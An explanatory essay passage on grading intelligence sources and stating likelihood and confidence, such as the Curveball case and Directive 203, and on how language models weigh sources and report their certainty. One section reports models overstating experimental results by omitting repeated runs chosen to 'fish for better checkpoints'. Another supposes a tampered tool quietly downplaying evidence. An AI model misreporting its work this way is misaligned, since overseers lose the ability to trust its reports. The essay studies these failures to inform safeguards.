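ODNI's Directive 206 lists the factors a descriptor may cover. They include the information's accuracy, completeness and age, possible denial and deception (hiding things or staging them), and technical features of how an agency collected the information. They also include the source's access, motives, bias and expertise, and validation, meaning checks that the source is who they claim to be and isn't under hostile control. The author covers only the factors that matter to the judgment. A large gap between the dates of the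 information and the report also calls for a descriptor, so a report issued yesterday about images from seven weeks ago needs one.

When an analyst uses an intelligence or diplomatic report, the source descriptor "shall be derived from source documents". An analyst who changes it substantially, for example from "a source with indirect access" to "a reliable source", must indicate the change and explain why. The rule probably exists because the collector knows the source and the analyst usually does not, since agencies protect identities. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public material, unless the material came from one of the agencies' own open-source reports.

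The source summary statement should give the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, name the sources that matter most to the key judgments, mention any special expertise behind the assessment, and identify sources that are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". Sources that repeat the same rumor, as the call and the article may do, don't meaningfully corroborate each other.

### Grading by letter and number

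An older method reduces all this to a letter for the source and a number for the content. The British Admiralty's intelligence division devised it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the scale, which has six levels for each. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that the source can't be judged, and 6 means that the content can't be. A source with no track record gets an F even if its report is plausible.

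The officer who assigns the grade should judge the source and the content separately, but people tend not to. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews early studies in which most grades paired a letter with the matching number, such as A1, B2 or C3. Graders seem to infer the number from the letter. This hides cases in which the two should differ, such as an honest source with an unlikely story (A5) or a known liar who happens to be right (E1).

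People who read the grades are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given only the grades of the reports about each. The captains later assigned a probability to each grade. In a third of cases the two sets of answers conflicted or did not distinguish between the grades. Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people with no such background, and the two groups responded similarly. Both gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight when judging how useful the information was, but gave the letter more weight when the question used the word "trustworthy".

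It is less clear when people are most inconsistent. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts repeated their own ratings more closely when the letter and number agreed. Kelly's group, which includes Mandel, reanalyzed those data with a different scoring rule, and the pattern disappeared. Participants in these experiments also saw only the grades, without a report, so analysts may be more consistent at work. Even so, human grading is not a high standard against which to judge an AI system that grades sources erratically.

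### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. He defected when US agencies were desperate for new sources on Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which draws on the weapons commission's 2005 report. Germany's intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the human-intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

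The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) branch never tried to validate Curveball. It saw itself as a "conduit" and held that validation was the analysts' job. But the analysts could check only whether his story was technically plausible and fitted other information, which on the whole it did, and they had no way to check Curveball himself. *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo from DIA to its superiors, records that the agency had no direct contact with him. According to the National Security Archive, only one American had ever met him.

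Warnings arrived all the same, and most of them stayed inside the CIA.

| When | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met him noticed a hangover, and heard excellent English from a man the Germans had described as speaking none | CIA operations officers; the CIA's weapons analysts knew of the worry about drink |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA operations officers and weapons analysts |
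| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile plants supposedly took | Analysts, who suspected an Iraqi trick |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service believed much of his story but found some of his behavior typical of fabricators | CIA operations officers and weapons analysts |
| Around October 2002 | A German official told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | CIA operations officers and, by the chief's account, the weapons analysts |

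Readers of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq learned none of this. The estimate attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered credible. "Credible" apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it as a judgment of the man. The other sources had each supplied only one report on the mobile plants, while Curveball had supplied about a hundred. DIA had declared one of these other sources a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report or attached the warning to it. Analysts therefore had to remember the warning, and by July the report was back in use.

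Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same sources before the UN Security Council in February 2003. In the weeks before, CIA operations officers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and the Germans, as the National Security Archive notes, refused to certify his information or hand over transcripts. Officials remember differently how far up the CIA these doubts went, but the doubts did not reach Powell. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, concluded that he had made the story up, probably to win asylum, and withdrew the reports.

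German officials later said in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. This is hard to reconcile with one of his best-known claims, that he was present at a production run in 1998 when an accident killed twelve people. When the officials gave this account, the German and American intelligence services each had reason to blame the other.

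An endnote citing any of Curveball's reports would have pointed to a real report that supported the sentence. The estimate also depended on his reports, since removing them would have changed the judgment. The estimate would therefore have passed every test in the previous section, even though the description of the source misled readers.

Today's rules would have helped somewhat. Access and validation are now on the list of factors, and a proper summary statement would have had to name Curveball as the most important source. The rule that descriptors derive from the source document would have helped less. The most serious doubts were in operational messages and emails, not in the reports, so an analyst could have copied the reports' description word for word and still misled readers.

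### Copying a description and composing one

When a drafting tool cites an intelligence report, it mostly has to copy the collector's description of the source. Ordinary software could insert that wording unaltered, compare any edited version with the original, and mark each change, which a tired analyst won't reliably do. The danger is that a model paraphrasing for brevity could drop "indirect" from "indirect access", a substantial change that nobody has marked or explained.

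Composing a description is harder because it requires knowledge about the source that may not be in the text. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared the models' labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets. The models flagged 85 to 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also flagged a third of the reliable ones, and all three models wrongly flagged right-leaning sites more often than others. NewsGuard's staff consider things such as correction policies, which a homepage may not show, so the models had to rely on signs such as tone. Those models are old now, but newer ones would have to work from the same homepages.

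*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes examples of such descriptions. A Llama model rated one site low because it "appears to be a think tank with a clear ideological bias", although professional raters consider the site highly credible. It rated another site low because it could find no information showing that the site was reputable. The raters agreed with the second rating, but the model's reason would justify only an F on the Admiralty scale, which means "cannot be judged". A description that presents a lack of information as a bad record is inaccurate even if the source turns out to be bad.

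The invented samples for the Country A sources show what a model would not know. Plain text marks what a model could take from the three documents, and italics mark what would have to come from the collector or someone else who knows about the source.

- **Satellite report:** Images taken seven weeks ago, sharp enough to show fuel trucks and new construction but not whether the trucks were full. *Country A probably knows when the satellite passes and has parked decoys at this site before.*
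- **Intercepted call:** One officer tells another that the launch crew's leave is cancelled, without saying how he knows. *The speaker works in supply and has no part in planning launches. He has no reason to think anyone is listening.*
- **Press article:** A newspaper quotes one unnamed official, who hints that the pause in testing is over but gives no date. *The official serves in the same command as the officer on the call.*

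The summary statement might then read:

> This assessment depends mainly on the satellite report, which is the only direct evidence of activity at the site and is seven weeks old. The call and the article are consistent with it, *but probably repeat one rumor from a single command, so we do not count them as separate confirmation.* None of the sources reports a decision by Country A's president to resume testing. *An imagery specialist who has followed the site for six years identified the trucks.*

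Without the italics, the statement would still be accurate sentence by sentence, and the supervisor would come away thinking that three independent sources agree.

What a model can report about a source depends partly on what collectors write down. If they note in the header of the intercept report that the speaker works in supply, the model can copy that. A model could also connect the official to the command if it had access to his personnel file. But collectors leave some facts out of reports to protect the source, and no improvement in the model will recover those.

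### What makes a source convincing to a model

Even an accurate descriptor might not match how much the source influenced the model's answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage each answer agreed with. Models sided with a passage considerably more often if its first line said it was about the question. Adding scientific references had little effect or even made models less likely to side with the passage. When the models rated each passage for persuasiveness, their ratings were only weakly related to which passages their answers agreed with. The models were not given web addresses or dates, so the study tested the effect of the text and not of the source's reputation.

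Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of reputation directly in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They attached different outlets' names to news stories with the same content and asked twelve models to choose the better story. Several models chose based on the outlet's name, and telling them to disregard the source mostly did not change this. Models also recognized outlets inconsistently. One model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its own name and 53 percent under its social media handle.

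Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found the same thing in newer models that searched for products, hotels and scientific papers. They looked at cases in which a model chose only one of two items, and one item met one fewer of the user's requirements. If the worse item came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site, the typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time. The effect shrank when they supplied information missing from the listing. Choosing a hotel is very different from judging an intercept, but this is some reason to think that a full descriptor would keep a model from relying on a source's general reputation.

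Models also rank sources by type. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Nearly all the models favored governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. That order is reasonable for a question about a building's height but a poor guide for intelligence work, where the government in question may have the most reason to lie. If Country A's foreign ministry denies that any test is planned, a model that follows this ranking could favor the denial because it comes from a government.

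A model's stated ratings of sources are an imperfect guide to how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues asked models which source was more credible and compared the replies with the models' choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the replies and choices favored opposite sources. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of false notices, then asked them to act on the notices using simulated tools, for example to make a payment. The models carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of the cases in which they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. Some of this must be obedience, since a user was asking. The rating step did help somewhat, because harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left it out.

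For Country A, then, a model could write "the speaker has no part in planning launches" and still give the call as much weight as if he did. A reviewer can test for this, much as one tests a citation, by changing the descriptor to call the speaker a known fabricator, running the model again, and checking whether the estimate falls. Human analysts can fail the same test. The CIA's weapons analysts knew of most of the warnings about Curveball, but their confidence in him hardly changed.

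### Several reports from one origin

Repetition can override a model's ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's claim twice, all 13 models shifted toward it and away from the government's version. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model removed up to 79 percent of the effect.

Anyone who wants to plant a story can exploit this. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) exposed deep-research agents to credible-looking but false web content and reported that it led them to false conclusions. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured the effect of copying. Microsoft's small phi4 model accepted 21 percent of lies about invented people when it saw a single report of each, and 90 percent when it saw three identical reprints under different outlets' names.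 A note explaining that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. These experiments show how models respond to planted material but do not measure how often models encounter it in ordinary use.

The same paper provides the best case for AI in this area, showing that a good model can discount copies if somebody tells it where they came from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the lies when it was given three reprints, and none when it was also given the note. A plain table of each report's original source, without instructions for using it, worked almost as well.

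Software can supply some of that information. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 news articles and found that about 19 percent had a near copy at another outlet. Their software caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that a language model had reworded, so they added a second test, which checks whether a report contains any names missing from the earlier one. They then planted false claims among 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of suspected copies. The share of planted claims it accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for reworded versions, while it accepted only slightly fewer true claims.

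No analyst can compare thousands of reports this way, and the Curveball case shows how doing so might help. A program that counted reports per source would have shown that almost all the reporting on the mobile plants came from one man. A program that matched new drafts against fabrication notices could have flagged the discredited source, provided that DIA's records linked his report to the notice. Both programs would need access to the files, but neither would need a particularly advanced model.

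Country A's call and article are a harder case because nobody copied anything and the two texts share hardly a phrase. The second test by Metales and colleagues recognized only 17 percent of the real articles that people had written by retelling a common source. A text comparison would probably classify the call and the article as independent, and the supervisor would discover the connection only if somebody had recorded where the two men work.

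## Statements of likelihood and confidence

After describing the sources on Country A, the author still has to combine them into a judgment. The supervisor needs to know how probable a missile test is and how well supported that estimate is.

### The rules for likelihood and confidence

ODNI's Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood from analytic confidence. Confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic.

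For likelihood, authors must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

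Fixed terms help keep readers from misreading vague estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. But the fixed terms are still broad. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, so a reader can't tell whether the analyst meant 56 percent or 79 percent.

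Directive 203 has no such table for confidence. It mentions "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level, but it neither defines the levels nor requires authors to use them. It does forbid authors from putting a confidence level in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, because readers can interpret the combination differently. Given the sentence "We have high confidence that Country A will likely resume tests," one reader might conclude that a test is nearly certain, while another might conclude that the chance is 55 to 80 percent and that the evidence for this range is good. An author who follows the rule would write: "Country A will likely resume missile tests within three months. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it depends mainly on satellite images that are seven weeks old."

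### How agencies and policymakers have understood confidence levels

The rule about separate sentences followed complaints from readers. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released after a records request, traces the history up to April 2019. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required products to indicate a level of confidence without defining the term, so agencies wrote their own guidance. Most used high, moderate and low, and all gave source quality the most weight. Some also considered the number and nature of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or possible deception. One agency could therefore have high confidence in the judgment on Country A while another, whose guidance covered the risk of decoys, had only moderate confidence on the same evidence.

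Senior officials found the results confusing, especially when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state the two separately in national-level products and in material for the president's daily briefing. The 2015 directive made this a general rule, but the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" confidence for most products, which would give readers little help in telling them apart.

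The university's paper also objects, more basically, that the same factors determine both probability and confidence. Good sources and sound logic support both a high probability and confidence in it. Its example of a nonsensical pair is a judgment, held with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a percentage for the judgment and a letter for the sources behind it, but later dropped the experiment. The paper offers the agencies four options: improve the guidance, make the levels more rigorous, replace them, or do nothing. It invites readers to say which they prefer.

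### The same likelihood from one report or five

A simple calculation shows why a reader needs both likelihood and confidence, even though the objection is right that they are related. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds that Country A will test a missile, then receives one strong report. The report's strength is how many times more probable the report would be if a test were coming than if it were not. A strength of 7/3, or about 2.33, changes the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70 percent.

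Five weaker reports can have the same effect. If each has a strength of about 1.185 and they are independent, their combined strength is 1.185 to the fifth power, again about 2.33. The analyst arrives at 70 percent and writes "likely" in both cases.

Suppose the agency withdraws one report because its source made it up. The judgment based on one strong report goes back to 50 percent, while the judgment based on five weak reports falls only to about 66 percent. If the agency withdraws a second weak report, that judgment falls to about 62 percent. It drops below the "likely" range only when four of the five reports have been withdrawn.

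This matters to a planner who can either act now or wait for the next satellite pass. Checking a report could change the decision if the 70 percent estimate depends on that report alone, but probably won't if the estimate depends on five.

The calculation assumes that the five reports are independent. If all five repeat one rumor, they should count as one report, and the analyst should have written 54 percent, a "roughly even chance", at the outset. The calculation also assumes that a withdrawn report has no weight, but sometimes it should count against the conclusion. Proof that Country A had staged the fuel trucks for the satellite, for example, might push the estimate below 50 percent.

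### How well calibrated analysts have been

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An analyst whose 70 percent forecasts come true seven times in ten is well calibrated at that level. But a forecaster who always gave the average rate of events as the probability could be perfectly calibrated and quite useless. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review of research on people and language models, therefore separates calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

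*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) measured both for 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, which appeared only in internal versions of their reports. Experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened in 1,514 cases.

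The analysts did very well, with estimates on the correct side of even odds in 94 percent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone who gave every event the average rate would have scored 0.240.

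Their probabilities were off by an average of 12.7 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this underconfidence afterward by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by replacing 75 percent with 90 percent, which reduced the average error to 4.6 points. They fitted this correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasts.

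Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, question how much the result proves. Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts were overconfident, but many of their forecasts extended five or more years ahead, while 96 percent of the Canadian ones extended less than a year. The analysts also scored almost perfectly on over half the questions, which suggests that many were easy. Experts rated each question's difficulty only after the outcome was known, when it may have seemed more predictable than it was. Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score penalizes overstating and understating a risk equally, although missing a war is usually much worse than a false alarm.

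A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covers 2,013 forecasts in words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated and underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main explanation. The evidence still comes from a single country's program. Most intelligence organizations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so nobody can say whether these analysts are typical.

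These studies also scored only likelihood, so they do not show whether analysts' high-confidence judgments have better support than their low-confidence ones. The National Intelligence University's paper concludes that years of revised guidance had failed to show that confidence levels give accurate insight into uncertainty. The human standard for judging AI is therefore quite good for likelihood, at least in Canada, but largely unmeasured for confidence.

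### Three measures of a model's confidence

Researchers who study language models use "confidence" to mean the probability that an answer is correct, which is closer to what Directive 203 calls likelihood. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes three ways to measure this confidence, which can give different results for the same question.

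Suppose the drafting tool must answer yes or no to whether Country A will test a missile within three months.

- **Internal probability:** The software reads the probability that the model computed for the word "yes". This might be 82 percent.
- **Worded confidence:** The model writes "I am 90 percent sure" or "we have high confidence".
- **Agreement:** The software asks the same question 20 times and counts the answers. If 15 are "yes", agreement is 75 percent.

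Confidence expressed in words is the easiest of the three to obtain and the only one that appears in an ordinary draft. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these expressions are just more generated text, because a model learns from its training how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

A model's stated confidence probably has some connection to what happened inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a recent finding that models compute a confidence value while they generate an answer, store it, and retrieve it when they state their confidence. This value contains information that the word probabilities lack. But the same paper cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal for calibration is unrelated to the signal for stated confidence. A model could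 therefore contain useful information about whether its answer is right and still state a confidence that does not reflect it.

The measured results are mostly poor. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that small models simply asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better. *Position* (2026), which reviews work on larger models too, describes modern models as often overconfident and notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

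People are overconfident on such tests too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia, at predicting football games and Academy Awards, and at identifying drawings, and both groups tended to be overconfident. The Canadian analysts were not overconfident, perhaps because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other skeptical readers.

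Training can improve a model's calibration, but calibration may remain worse on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines two of the measures by taking the most common answer across several runs and averaging the confidence that the model stated in those runs. On questions like those in training, a new training method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 points. On unfamiliar questions, the gap fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still nearly twice the gap on familiar ones. Questions about a secret missile program are likely to be unfamiliar, since a company that trains models will have few such questions with known answers.

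### Guessing and overstating

A model can also fail to report that it has no basis for an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. They gave the models no search tools and told them to answer only if confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one. They then calculated how often each model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, to the questions it did not get right. They call this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate. In 2025 it was 81 percent for GPT-5 and 64 percent for Grok 4.

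The testing company Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, has since updated the test, so newer results are only roughly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives guessing rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

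These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they do not mean that more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of all questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 percent of the whole test. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong, if the company still calculates its overall score as it did in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 thus got more questions right, but about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

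The two Gemini models show that a high guessing rate is not inevitable. But an agency would not want a tool that declined every hard question, since Directive 203 calls for analysts to make difficult judgments. The supervisor needs an estimate and a plain statement of how little evidence supports it. The guessing test doesn't measure whether a model can provide both. A tool that can search the agency's files might also guess less often.

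A separate problem arises when a model has evidence that should lower a reader's confidence but leaves it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new method of training AI models. Neither came close to matching a recent human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's gave no real improvement.

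Both models' write-ups overstated these results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

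Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reviewer who checked each sentence would have found little to correct, and would have had to read the records of the runs to learn that the results were weak. This evidence comes from one task, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. But the equivalent in intelligence analysis would be serious. A drafting tool might run its Country A analysis ten times, report the run with the clearest result, and omit the other nine.

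### What readers infer from a model's wording

Even when a model has a useful internal probability, readers may not learn it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured the difference between models' internal probabilities and readers' estimates. In the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), people read a model's answer and explanation, without seeing its internal probability, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

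The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and checked how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, while readers' confidence was higher for it in only 59 or 60 percent. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

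When Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. In the researchers' simulation of what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates became noticeably more accurate.

The models in this study are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini), and most of the readers had no expertise in the subject and no sources to check. A supervisor who has the satellite report should do better. Still, the study suggests that agencies could let software choose the likelihood term from a tested probability, so that a model does not write "very likely" just because the phrase suits the paragraph.

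### Whether any of these measures describes the sources

That step would help with likelihood. For analytic confidence, suppose the drafting tool estimates 70 percent from each of the two files in the earlier example, one with a single strong report and the other with five weak reports.

Its internal probability for "yes" would be about 70 percent in both cases, so the supervisor could not tell from that number which file it came from. Agreement across runs would have the same problem, since 14 of 20 runs could answer "yes" for each file. It can also mislead, because the supervisor might treat 20 unanimous runs like 20 analysts who agree. All the runs read the same file, so if the one strong report is false, they will probably all be wrong.

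A confidence level stated in words could at least distinguish the two files. A model can count the reports, read their source descriptors, and write "moderate confidence, because this judgment depends on a single report". That explanation is useful, and the supervisor can check it, but it doesn't show that the word "moderate" reflects the strength of the sources. The calibration studies above don't test this, because they treat stated confidence as a probability and compare it with whether the answer was right. To test it, an agency would have to give the model many pairs of files that support the same likelihood with different amounts of evidence, and see whether the confidence level changes. On present evidence, an AI confidence statement is at best a probability accompanied by a description of the sources.

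An agency could instead remove sources one at a time, as in the test for citations, and measure how much the estimate changes, which is closer to what Directive 203 requires. Removing the single strong report would lower the estimate by 20 points, while removing any one of the five weak reports would lower it by about four. Software could then add a sentence such as "Without the satellite report, this estimate would fall from 70 to 48 percent", which gives the supervisor more information than "moderate confidence" does.

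This would measure how much the judgment depends on each source, but not how good the source is. An unrecorded link between sources, such as the one between the call and the article, would also make the judgment look better supported than it is. Analysts have the same problem when nobody tells them that two sources share an origin, but they can phone the office that collected the report and ask.

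### Whether a long record of scores would be enough

A defender of AI could reply that none of this matters much if the numbers are reliable. A weather forecast is useful to people who don't know how it was made, because forecasters have a long record. A model can build a record much faster than an analyst can, by answering thousands of questions with known outcomes in a few days. The 15 Canadian analysts each produced about 100 scored forecasts over the whole study.

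If a perfectly calibrated analyst has made 20 forecasts at 70 percent, chance alone could easily leave anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of them correct, so the record is weak evidence of the analyst's calibration. With 1,000 such forecasts from a model, the range narrows to about 67 to 73 percent. An agency could then correct the model's probabilities as Mandel and Barnes corrected the analysts', without needing to know whether the model's stated confidence reflects anything inside it. For short-term forecasts that resolve clearly, this is a strong argument, and agencies that don't score their analysts are poorly placed to object to it.

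But the record applies only to the version of the model that was tested and to questions like those in the test. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports larger errors on unfamiliar questions, so a model with an excellent record on elections and oil prices may do much worse on Country A, whose government is trying to mislead anyone viewing the satellite images. The test questions must also resolve after the model's training ends, or the model may have learned the answers. An agency that replaces its model every few months would have little time to collect new questions for each version.

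Many judgments never receive a score. Mandel and Barnes could use only 1,514 of the 3,881 judgments they started with, or 39 percent. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, such as why a government acted as it did, and others were conditional or too vague. *Position* points out that a model cannot supply the correct answers needed to measure its own calibration, so someone else has to provide them, and perhaps nobody can for judgments about a foreign government's secrets.

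A score is an average over many forecasts. If 70 percent of a model's "70 percent" forecasts come true, that is equally consistent with a Country A estimate that depends on five sound reports and one that depends on a fabricator. A supervisor who has to decide about this particular estimate cannot tell from the record which kind it is.

Agencies could, however, score confidence differently, by recording how far each affected judgment moves when they withdraw a report or receive an important new one. Judgments held with high confidence should generally move less than those held with low confidence. This would work for both analysts and models, without waiting for the event itself.

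## Stated reasoning and whether it reports the real grounds

The reasoning behind a judgment is supposed to show why it deserves its stated likelihood and confidence. A drafting tool asked about Country A might write that fuel trucks came to the site before the last two launches, that the call and the article probably repeat one rumor, that a launch would explain the new construction better than an engine test would, and that a missile test is therefore likely. The supervisor can read those steps as an argument for the judgment or as a report of how the tool reached it. The steps may make a good argument even if they are worthless as a report.

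### Justification and origin

A justification gives reasons that support a claim, while an explanation of origin describes what caused the author to hold it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction for science in 1938. In a stock example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it accounts for how benzene behaves, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it.

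A reviewer can judge a justification without trusting its author, because its quality doesn't depend on the author's honesty. The supervisor can check whether fuel trucks preceded the last two launches and judge whether "likely" follows from that. Directive 203 mostly requires this kind of reasoning from analysts, and a model can sometimes supply it as well as a person can.

How the author reached the conclusion matters when the supervisor depends on the author for something the argument does not show, such as which evidence was left out. Suppose an analyst has predicted a missile test in each of the past four quarters and would predict another on almost any evidence. The analyst looks for signs of a launch, finds trucks and cancelled leave, and never checks whether seasonal maintenance could explain them. Every sentence in the report is true, but a colleague less committed to the prediction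 would have written a different report from the same files.

Deception makes this worse, because a deceiver chooses arguments that will survive review. If a hostile service had tampered with the drafting tool so that it played down launch preparations, the tool would make fair points, such as that the pictures are seven weeks old and that an engine test is possible, rather than openly dismiss the trucks.

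The supervisor also depends on the author for evidence that nobody else in the office can weigh. An imagery specialist identifies the vehicles as fuel trucks from their outlines, and the supervisor, who sees only gray rectangles, has to accept the identification. Suppose the identification and the intercepted call would each double the odds of a test. If the odds start even, the two together raise the probability to 80 percent. But if the specialist read about the call first and saw fuel trucks because of it, the pictures add nothing to the call and the probability should be 67 percent, even though the written argument could be identical.

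### The case for auditing people and not models

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, which proposes logs of analysts' judgments in place of finished reports, treats the origin of a judgment as the reason to keep AI from making it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers hold an analyst accountable for the reasoning behind a judgment as well as for the judgment.
2. They can do so only with a record of why the author actually reached it.
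3. A model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of this, however fluent it is.
4. A human analyst can supply such a record, if software captures each judgment as the analyst forms it and nobody revises it afterward.
5. Models may therefore sort, tag and present material, but people must make the judgments.

The article states the third premise without citing evidence, and not everyone would accept it. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the share was 38 percent.

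The fourth premise, that analysts know why they reached their judgments, is mostly implicit, but the argument needs it as much as the others. The writers concede that analysts have often formed judgments "reflexively" and recorded them poorly, but they treat this as a record-keeping failure that software can now correct. If analysts don't know why they reached their judgments, the software will preserve an inaccurate account. The writers are building such a system and acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated it over a long track record.

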